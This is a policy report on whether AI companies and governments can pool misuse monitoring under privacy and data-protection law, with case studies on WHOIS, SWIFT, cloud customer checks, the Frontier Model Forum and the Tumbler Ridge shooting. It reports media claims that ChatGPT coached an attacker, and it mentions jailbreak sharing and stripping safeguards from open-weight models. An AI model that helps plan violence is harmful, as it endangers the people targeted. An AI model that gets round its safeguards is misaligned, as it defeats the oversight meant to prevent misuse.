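The figures on abuse itself conflict. An ICANN review in 2022 found that fewer domains were appearing on security blocklists than in late 2017, mainly because spam had fallen. Interisle, a consultancy, counted 61% more phishing attacks in the year to April 2022 than in the year before. Neither figure isolates the effect of WHOIS, and the pandemic changed online crime over the same period. Some of the people who compile blocklists also used WHOIS to find related domains, so a shorter list could mean less crime or less detection.

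Privacy advocates point out that the old system published the home addresses of ordinary people, including some with reason to fear a stalker. They also doubt that criminals gave their real details when registering domains. Clayton and Mansfield found in a 2014 study that domains used for harmful purposes were often registered through services that hid the owner, and that many of the other owners had given phone numbers that did not work.

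False details can still be useful. If a criminal registers 200 domains with one invented email address, the address connects them even though it identifies nobody. An ICANN working group considered replacing each owner's email address with a code that stayed the same across that owner's domains. Its outside lawyers advised that the code would probably still be personal data, like the user codes that could link AI accounts across regions.

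EU lawmakers later restored some access. Under the NIS 2 directive of 2022, domain companies must answer justified requests for hidden details within 72 hours. That may be fast enough for a fraud investigation, but a phishing site can do most of its damage within a day. Investigators also have to know which domain to ask about, so these requests do not replace the old search for unknown domains.

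An AI provider would lose less than these researchers did, because it can often still compare its own account and billing records centrally. The WHOIS experience applies better to linking accounts across companies. If an attacker uses both Anthropic's own service and Amazon Bedrock, neither company can look up the attacker's account with the other, and each may be cautious about answering the other's requests.

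### Data localization and corporate security

*The Effects of Data Localization on Cybersecurity* (Swire and Kennedy-Mayo, 2022) examines how companies' defense of their own networks would be affected if a country banned transfers of personal data abroad. In Europe, personal data can include network addresses. The paper reviews the 14 categories of security measures then listed in ISO 27002, an international standard, and concludes that a ban would harm 13 of them.

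Suppose an intruder uses an employee's stolen password to log in at a company's Paris office and then in Singapore. Each login may look normal on its own. A security team that sees both can notice that the employee appears to be on two continents, but under a ban on exporting logs, each office would see only one login. The ban could also stop the company from hiring an outside firm that compares attacks on many clients, or from warning other companies about an IP address used in attacks.

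A later paper, *Risks to Cybersecurity from Data Localization*, examines the same problem from the attacker's side, using a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. It argues that localization would hinder defenders who search for hidden intruders or test a network by attacking it. Several of its authors worked for CrowdStrike, a security company whose products depend on pooling data from customers around the world. They know the work well, but they also have a commercial interest in letting such data cross borders.

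Neither paper measures detection before and after a localization law. The 13 categories are kinds of security work that a ban could affect, so counting them doesn't measure how many intrusions would go unnoticed. The analysis also assumes a strict ban, while many laws that restrict the export of AI prompts allow it under certain conditions.

Defenders of localization can answer that a single global store gives thieves a single target. In 2023, hackers linked to China used one stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organisations. The US Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft, which could see activity across all its customers, had not noticed. The State Department, one of those customers, discovered the intrusion because it had paid for more detailed logs of its own mailboxes and its staff had written their own alert.

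Of the cases here, Swire's has the mechanism closest to misuse spread over several AI accounts, because the defender can no longer connect two events that look harmless separately. How much this reduces detection is unknown. The experiments by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues are better evidence of the size of the effect, and they found a moderate benefit from comparing accounts. Swire's analysis also doesn't rule out sharing only alerts or counts.

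### European bank payments

SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. It used to keep copies of all its messages in both the Netherlands and the United States. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain large numbers of messages from the American copy for its Terrorist Finance Tracking Program. The *New York Times* revealed the program in 2006, and European privacy regulators concluded that SWIFT had broken data protection law.

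SWIFT responded by building a centre in Switzerland. From January 2010 it stored messages between European banks only in Europe, which put them largely out of reach of the subpoenas. A US cloud company that moved a misuse log to Frankfurt would not get the same protection, because it would still be subject to US orders.

The EU and the United States had signed a temporary agreement to continue the data transfers, but the European Parliament rejected it in February 2010 by 378 votes to 196. A revised agreement took effect on 1 August. For about seven months, the Treasury received no new messages from the European store, although it kept the data it already had and could still obtain messages stored in the United States.

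That gap could have shown how useful the European messages were, but public reviews of the program count the leads it produced and not those it missed. The reviews describe some successes, such as tracing within hours how Anders Breivik had moved money before the 2011 attacks in Norway. These show that payment records can help an investigation, but officials who wanted the secret program to continue chose them. The examples cannot show that an attack succeeded because of the gap or that a narrower system would have missed the same evidence.

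The 2010 agreement restored access with conditions. Europol, the EU's police agency, must check that each American request is justified and as narrow as possible. Treasury analysts may search the messages only when they already have information linking the subject to terrorism, and they must delete unused data within five years. Overseers, including one appointed by the EU, can block searches. The agreement excludes payments within the EU's single euro payments system.

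Critics argued that the controls were weaker than they looked. Because SWIFT could not pick out individual suspects' messages, it still sent data in bulk, most of it about innocent people. In 2011 Europol's data protection supervisors found the written American requests too general for Europol to check properly. In 2013, after reports that US intelligence had tapped SWIFT directly, the Parliament called for the agreement to be suspended. The Commission said it had found no breach and kept the agreement in place. It also dropped plans for a European system to search the data locally, partly because of the cost.

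The arrangement is a useful precedent for releasing AI records about a known suspect. If a provider in the United States had evidence that a particular group was planning an attack, a European body could check a request to search prompts held in Frankfurt before the search began. The arrangement is a much worse model for discovering unknown misuse, because the agreement forbids data mining and automated profiling, and a monitor that groups millions of prompts to find suspicious patterns does both.

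## Proposals to pool misuse monitoring across companies and governments

Proposals to pool AI misuse monitoring range from inspecting customers' activity across a whole cloud platform to agreeing on a definition of "severe". In general, the more the pooled material reveals about people, the harder it is to remove the legal obstacles.

| What companies would pool | Main legal obstacle | Change that could remove it |
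| --- | --- | --- |
| Full prompts and outputs | EU rulings against indiscriminate retention, and secrecy duties | None likely for bulk pooling; a treaty could allow searches about known suspects |
| Account identities | Limits on giving customer records to governments and rivals | A statute like those that let banks share suspicions |
| Indicators of misuse | Uncertainty under privacy and competition law | Legal protection for defined indicators without personal details |
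| Incident reports | Confidentiality duties, and contracts that keep developers from seeing prompts | A reporting duty that also covers cloud hosts, limited to safety signals |
| Common standards | Very little, though countries define misuse differently | An agreed list of offences that most countries prohibit |

### Full content and inspection in the cloud

A shared store of every provider's prompts would give investigators the most data to compare, but a law requiring one would probably fail in the EU. In Digital Rights Ireland (2014) and Tele2 Sverige (2016), the Court of Justice rejected laws that made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's communications. Those records showed who had contacted whom and when, but not what they said. Later rulings allowed such retention for limited periods when a country faces a serious threat to national security. Prompts are much more revealing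 than call records, so a permanent store of them would be harder to defend.

In the United States, a government order to search everyone's prompts could make AI companies agents of the state, subject to the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches. Congress avoided this problem with child abuse images by requiring companies to report what they find without requiring them to look for it. A treaty could allow searches for data on a known suspect, as the SWIFT agreement does for bank payments, but such searches would not help find misuse that no one already suspects.

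Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, consider narrower monitoring by cloud companies. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company is a large cloud host. Automated software would monitor selected customers and keep logs only when a highly precise classifier found a particular kind of misuse, such as work on pathogens. A second system would look for unusual amounts of computing, because some misuse, such as searching software for vulnerabilities, works better when a model runs for a long time. If both systems raised an alarm, the company could inspect specific logs, unless the activity fitted the known business of a verified customer.

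Requiring both monitoring systems to flag a customer would reduce false alarms but miss more attackers. Suppose each system wrongly flags 1% of a million innocent customers, or 10,000 of them, and catches 90% of attackers. If the systems' errors are unrelated, only about 100 innocent customers would trigger both alarms, as would about 81% of attackers. In practice the errors would overlap, because a legitimate security firm asks about software flaws and also uses a lot of computing. The company would therefore need to know who its security customers are.

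Cloud hosts already inspect traffic to the models they offer, so the larger change would be for them to compare results with each other. Customers who rent only hardware and run their own model are harder to monitor because the cloud company normally cannot see what they are doing. Goemans and colleagues suggest that confidential computing might eventually help, but they doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally and commercially viable. They are also unsure whether misuse will need enough computing power to be noticeable.

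### Checking who the customer is

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies check AI developers' identities, keep records and refuse service to those who break the rules, as airlines do with passengers. A cloud company can probably tell from billing and technical data whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much computing it has used. It cannot tell what data the customer trained on without access to the customer's files.

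This scheme targets the few customers who rent enough chips to build the most advanced models. It excludes services that offer ready-made models, so it would not cover the Frankfurt insurer. Goemans and colleagues discuss identity checks more broadly, as one way to detect dangerous misuse in the cloud.

The US Department of Commerce proposed a similar rule in January 2024 that would have required cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025, lists the rule as not enacted. By then, President Trump had revoked one of the two executive orders behind it.

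Goemans and colleagues write that others have "deemed" such checks incompatible with privacy rules. The document they cite, *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) by the technology think tank ITIF, is more cautious. ITIF argued that reporting customers' names and addresses to the government raised concerns under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, which bars providers from disclosing such records unless an exception applies. It also predicted that the EU would act against the rule.

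Both objections mainly concern giving records to the US government. They are much weaker against a cloud company that checks a passport, notes the result and deletes the scan. European banks can verify their customers' identities under the GDPR because anti-money-laundering law requires them to, and lawmakers could create a similar duty for cloud companies. Identity checks are therefore compatible with privacy law if a statute limits what companies keep and who receives it.

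ITIF's practical objections are harder to answer. Attackers can use stolen payment cards, hide behind shell companies or buy accounts that are already verified. A company cannot reliably separate foreign customers from domestic ones without checking everyone's identity, and a collection of scanned passports would attract thieves. In Anthropic's stolen-credentials case, an identity check would have identified the victim rather than the criminals. It would have been more useful in the distillation case, because the networks would have needed convincing identities for thousands of accounts.

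The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* points out the downsides of identity checks. The institute was studying an alternative in which cloud companies would form a consortium against abuse and might in return be exempt from the checks.

AI companies could also tell each other whom they have banned, so that a criminal group could not just move from Claude to ChatGPT. This would be riskier for users than an identity check, because each company would be passing on an accusation against a named person. If the accusation concerned a crime, Article 10 of the GDPR might prohibit sharing it unless a law authorized the sharing.

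Banking law provides a model. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets American banks share information about customers they suspect of money laundering or financing terrorism, and protects them from lawsuits for doing so. From July 2027, EU law will allow banks to form similar partnerships under regulatory supervision. A version for AI companies should list the offences it covers, set deletion dates and let people challenge entries about them. Private matching could let two companies compare lists and see only the accounts that appear on both.

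### Indicators shared between rivals

The leading US companies already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit founded in 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes an agreement that its member firms signed in March 2025. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement is voluntary and covers three subjects:

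- **Vulnerabilities**, such as jailbreaks and other ways around a model's safeguards.
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including information about who might be responsible.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive through its exchange only for listed safety and security purposes, which include detecting threats, profiling attackers and improving their monitoring. According to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and used the shared material to write guidance on prompts that have both harmless and dangerous uses in biology and cybersecurity. The Forum says this has improved members' safeguards, but it does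 not say how many attackers the exchange has helped catch.

The agreement covers some kinds of misuse more clearly than others. An intruder who uses a stolen key has gained unauthorised access, so a member could warn the others. A fraudster who pays for an account and asks for persuasive emails has not broken in and may not have bypassed a safeguard, and this misuse does not clearly fall under any of the three subjects.

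In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect distillation that breaks their terms of service. The same month, Toner (2026), a policy researcher at Georgetown University, told a US Senate committee that all three had published information about such copying by Chinese firms. Distillation suits this kind of cooperation because companies can recognise much of it without sharing sensitive customer material, such as patient records or draft contracts. But the companies also have a commercial interest in stopping it, and one could use a request for information about a suspicious customer to learn who its rival's customers are.

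Competition law could become a problem if the companies agreed to refuse the same customers. Sharing facts and deciding separately whom to ban is safer. US competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, but they were not considering AI prompts.

Sharing the text of a jailbreak usually raises few problems under privacy law, but a network address or account name may be personal data. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies that shared technical signs of an attack if they first removed personal details unrelated to the threat. Congress let the act lapse in autumn 2025 and then revived it for only months at a time, which makes it a poor basis for a permanent system. A lasting law that covered defined indicators of AI misuse would solve much of the problem.

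The Forum says that uncertainty about what companies may legally share can undermine the exchange, and that members will share less if taking part could expose them to reporting duties or penalties. The second concern is a reasonable argument for keeping voluntary exchanges separate from official reports, although that separation also suits companies that would rather not tell a regulator about their failures.

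A larger gap is that an attacker can move to xAI or a Chinese developer, neither of which belongs to the Forum. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other leading AI companies and is exploring what it could appropriately exchange with governments.

### What the AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are meant to reduce severe risks from advanced models. They rely on risk management and reports of serious incidents, and none explicitly requires companies to inspect prompts.

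| Law | Who reports incidents | Deadline | Position on prompt monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Not explicitly required; the code gives it as an example of a safeguard |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Not required |
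| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Not required |

Article 55 requires providers to test their models, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Under the code of practice, companies must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that companies following the code are presumed to comply with the Act, which gives them a strong reason to sign.

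The code also expects companies to keep watching for risks after releasing a model. A company could do this partly through user feedback and incident reports, without storing every user's prompts. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that periodic outside evaluations are poorly suited to detecting misuse that unfolds over a long period. Their argument supports continuous monitoring but leaves open who should hold the records.

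SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million for violating it. So if a company's framework promises to monitor prompts for weapons research, California can enforce that promise even though the law doesn't require such monitoring. Companies must also report certain incidents, including harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Most fraud and ordinary hacking would fall well below that threshold.

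All three laws put the reporting duty mainly on a model's developer, who may not know what has happened. If someone used Fable through Bedrock in a serious attack, Anthropic might learn of it only from AWS, the victim or the news. Lawmakers could require the company hosting the model to report too, or to send the developer a safety signal.

The EU AI Act's reporting duty can give a company a legal basis under the GDPR for including necessary personal data in a report. SB 53 can't provide that basis because it is an American law, so a company reporting to California about a European customer should leave out personal details where it can. The customer's secrecy duties may also require the company to describe an incident without quoting the prompts.

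### Tumbler Ridge and warnings to the police

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* reports that she shot her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at a secondary school. Police found her dead in the school, apparently by suicide.

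OpenAI had banned the B.C. mass shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers. They banned it but did not find "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for contacting the police. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that staff had considered referring the account to the police. After police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, despite a system meant to recognise banned users who return.

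OpenAI already had what it needed to detect the first account in this case, which is sometimes used to argue for more monitoring. It held the conversations, its filter worked, and people reviewed them. OpenAI failed to warn anyone because of its threshold for making a referral. Sharing records with other AI companies would not have changed that decision, though better linking of accounts within OpenAI might have exposed the second account sooner.

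Such a case is harder to handle under designs that keep prompts from the provider. If an employee of the Frankfurt insurer made similar threats on a system using Private Safety Processing, OpenAI would learn only their category and severity. The insurer would have to read the conversation and decide whether to call the police. It would know the employee better than OpenAI would, but it might have no one trained to judge a threat of violence.

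OpenAI has since loosened its referral criteria. It may now refer a case even if the user has not discussed a target, a method and a time, and it consults mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases. O’Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it found the account today. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who open new accounts.

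The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026. The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) says the bill would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly and require protocols for crises involving self-harm, suicide or violence. Companies would also have to be open about their thresholds for reporting a crisis, according to To Do Canada's *What Bill C-34 Could Mean for Children Under 16 on Social Media*. This suggests they could still choose those thresholds, but the law firm Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* notes that the bill leaves key details to later regulations.

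Pressure for stricter rules grew in September after media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the attacker. British Columbia's attorney general asked for a Criminal Code change to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the fall, but it was unclear whether he meant the existing bill (The Canadian Press, *Parliament to address AI safety*, 2026). LeBrun (2026), in *Mark Carney’s Plan to Check Ages of Social Media Users*, reported that the bill was still dividing its supporters in mid-November. Much of that dispute concerned age checks on social media.

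European law already imposes some duties to warn. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to tell the authorities if they become aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Whether this covers a private conversation with an AI assistant is unsettled. In Germany, section 138 of the Criminal Code makes it an offence to credibly learn of a planned murder and not report it in time, which could apply to a human reviewer but not to an automated filter.

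A duty to report what a company already knows is easier to reconcile with privacy law than a duty to search for threats, but it also gives companies a reason to avoid learning about threats. Lawmakers could reduce that incentive by protecting companies that monitor carefully and report in good faith.

### The case against pooling

Opponents of central monitoring object first to surveillance. People tell AI systems about illnesses, affairs, debts and legal trouble, often in more detail than they would put in an email. A government could change the search terms of a system built to find biological weapons and use it to find political opponents or undocumented migrants. A system's purpose can widen easily and without a new law. The Forum's exchange began with serious risks to public safety, and about a year later three members were also using it against companies that copied their models, though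 this was a much milder change than political surveillance.

A pooled store would also give hackers one place to steal from and courts one place to send an order. If each company kept its own records, a breach at one would expose only that company's customers. Storing only indicators in the pool would reduce the damage, though a leaked list of suspected criminals could still ruin an innocent person's reputation.

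Monitoring can also discourage lawful use. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance. A before-and-after comparison cannot prove that the revelations caused the drop, and reading an encyclopaedia differs from talking to a chatbot. But someone with violent thoughts might stop mentioning them to ChatGPT if they expected OpenAI to call the police, and the company would then lose the chance to calm them down or direct them to help.

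False reports do more harm when companies share them. Suppose 100 of a service's 100 million users are planning serious violence. If its reviewers refer 90 of those 100 to the police and wrongly refer one in every 10,000 of the other users, the police will receive about 10,000 false reports along with the 90 correct ones. If the company also shares the names with its rivals, those 10,000 innocent people could lose access to every major AI service.

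Heavy penalties could make over-reporting worse. The Epoch Times commentary *Bill C-34's AI provisions* argues that unclear duties, backed by fines of up to 3% of global revenue, would push companies towards excessive caution. Companies already have a reason to over-report, because failing to report a future attacker leads to a scandal, while reporting an innocent user usually leads to no more than a complaint. Penalties for careless reports and a right for users to see and correct reports about them would better balance these incentives.

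Users can also avoid monitoring by switching to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, where no provider sees the prompts. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that these models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Users can also remove many of their safeguards. Researchers have needed fewer than 100 training examples to restore dangerous knowledge after attempts to remove it from a model. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing AI-generated child abuse images.

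Attackers can switch to open-weight models, which limits what central monitoring can achieve but does not make it useless. An attacker who switches may have to accept a weaker model, pay for hardware and solve technical problems alone. Many criminals are careless or in a hurry, like the group that used one stolen key for three weeks. But the most capable attackers are the most likely to switch, and they may be the ones a government most wants to find.

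Law firms and hospitals might leave too, for lawful reasons. If they ran open-weight models themselves, their prompts would stay private, but they would lose the provider's filters and warnings about stolen credentials. ITIF similarly warned that foreign customers might leave American cloud companies to avoid identity reporting. Nobody has measured how many users would move, so a government should start with the least intrusive forms of pooling and watch how customers respond.

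These objections are strongest against pooling prompts and lists of names, and much weaker against sharing the text of a jailbreak, which helps every company improve its filters and usually doesn't identify anyone.

### Common standards and the British compact

Companies and governments could agree on categories of misuse, severity levels and definitions without exchanging user data. OpenAI and AWS may currently mean different things by a "severe" alert, which would make their alerts hard to compare. The Forum recommends defining reportable incidents precisely, because a broad definition produces so many reports that officials may miss the serious ones.

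Privacy law hardly restricts such standards, but countries disagree about what counts as misuse. A common list could start with ransomware, biological weapons and child abuse images, and leave out political speech. Many countries would need to take part. Heim and colleagues warn that AI work could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight.

Britain has proposed an agreement that might include some pooled misuse monitoring. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November 2026 that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. In early December it was still a proposal for countries to negotiate.

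The section on incidents could give countries a common definition of a serious AI incident, and perhaps a standard form for reporting one. The announced subjects do not include sharing prompts or account identities. Even if the G20 adopted the compact, it would be a statement of principles and would not override the GDPR or release a German doctor from the duty of confidentiality. Changing those rules would take legislation, or a binding treaty that the countries concerned put into effect.
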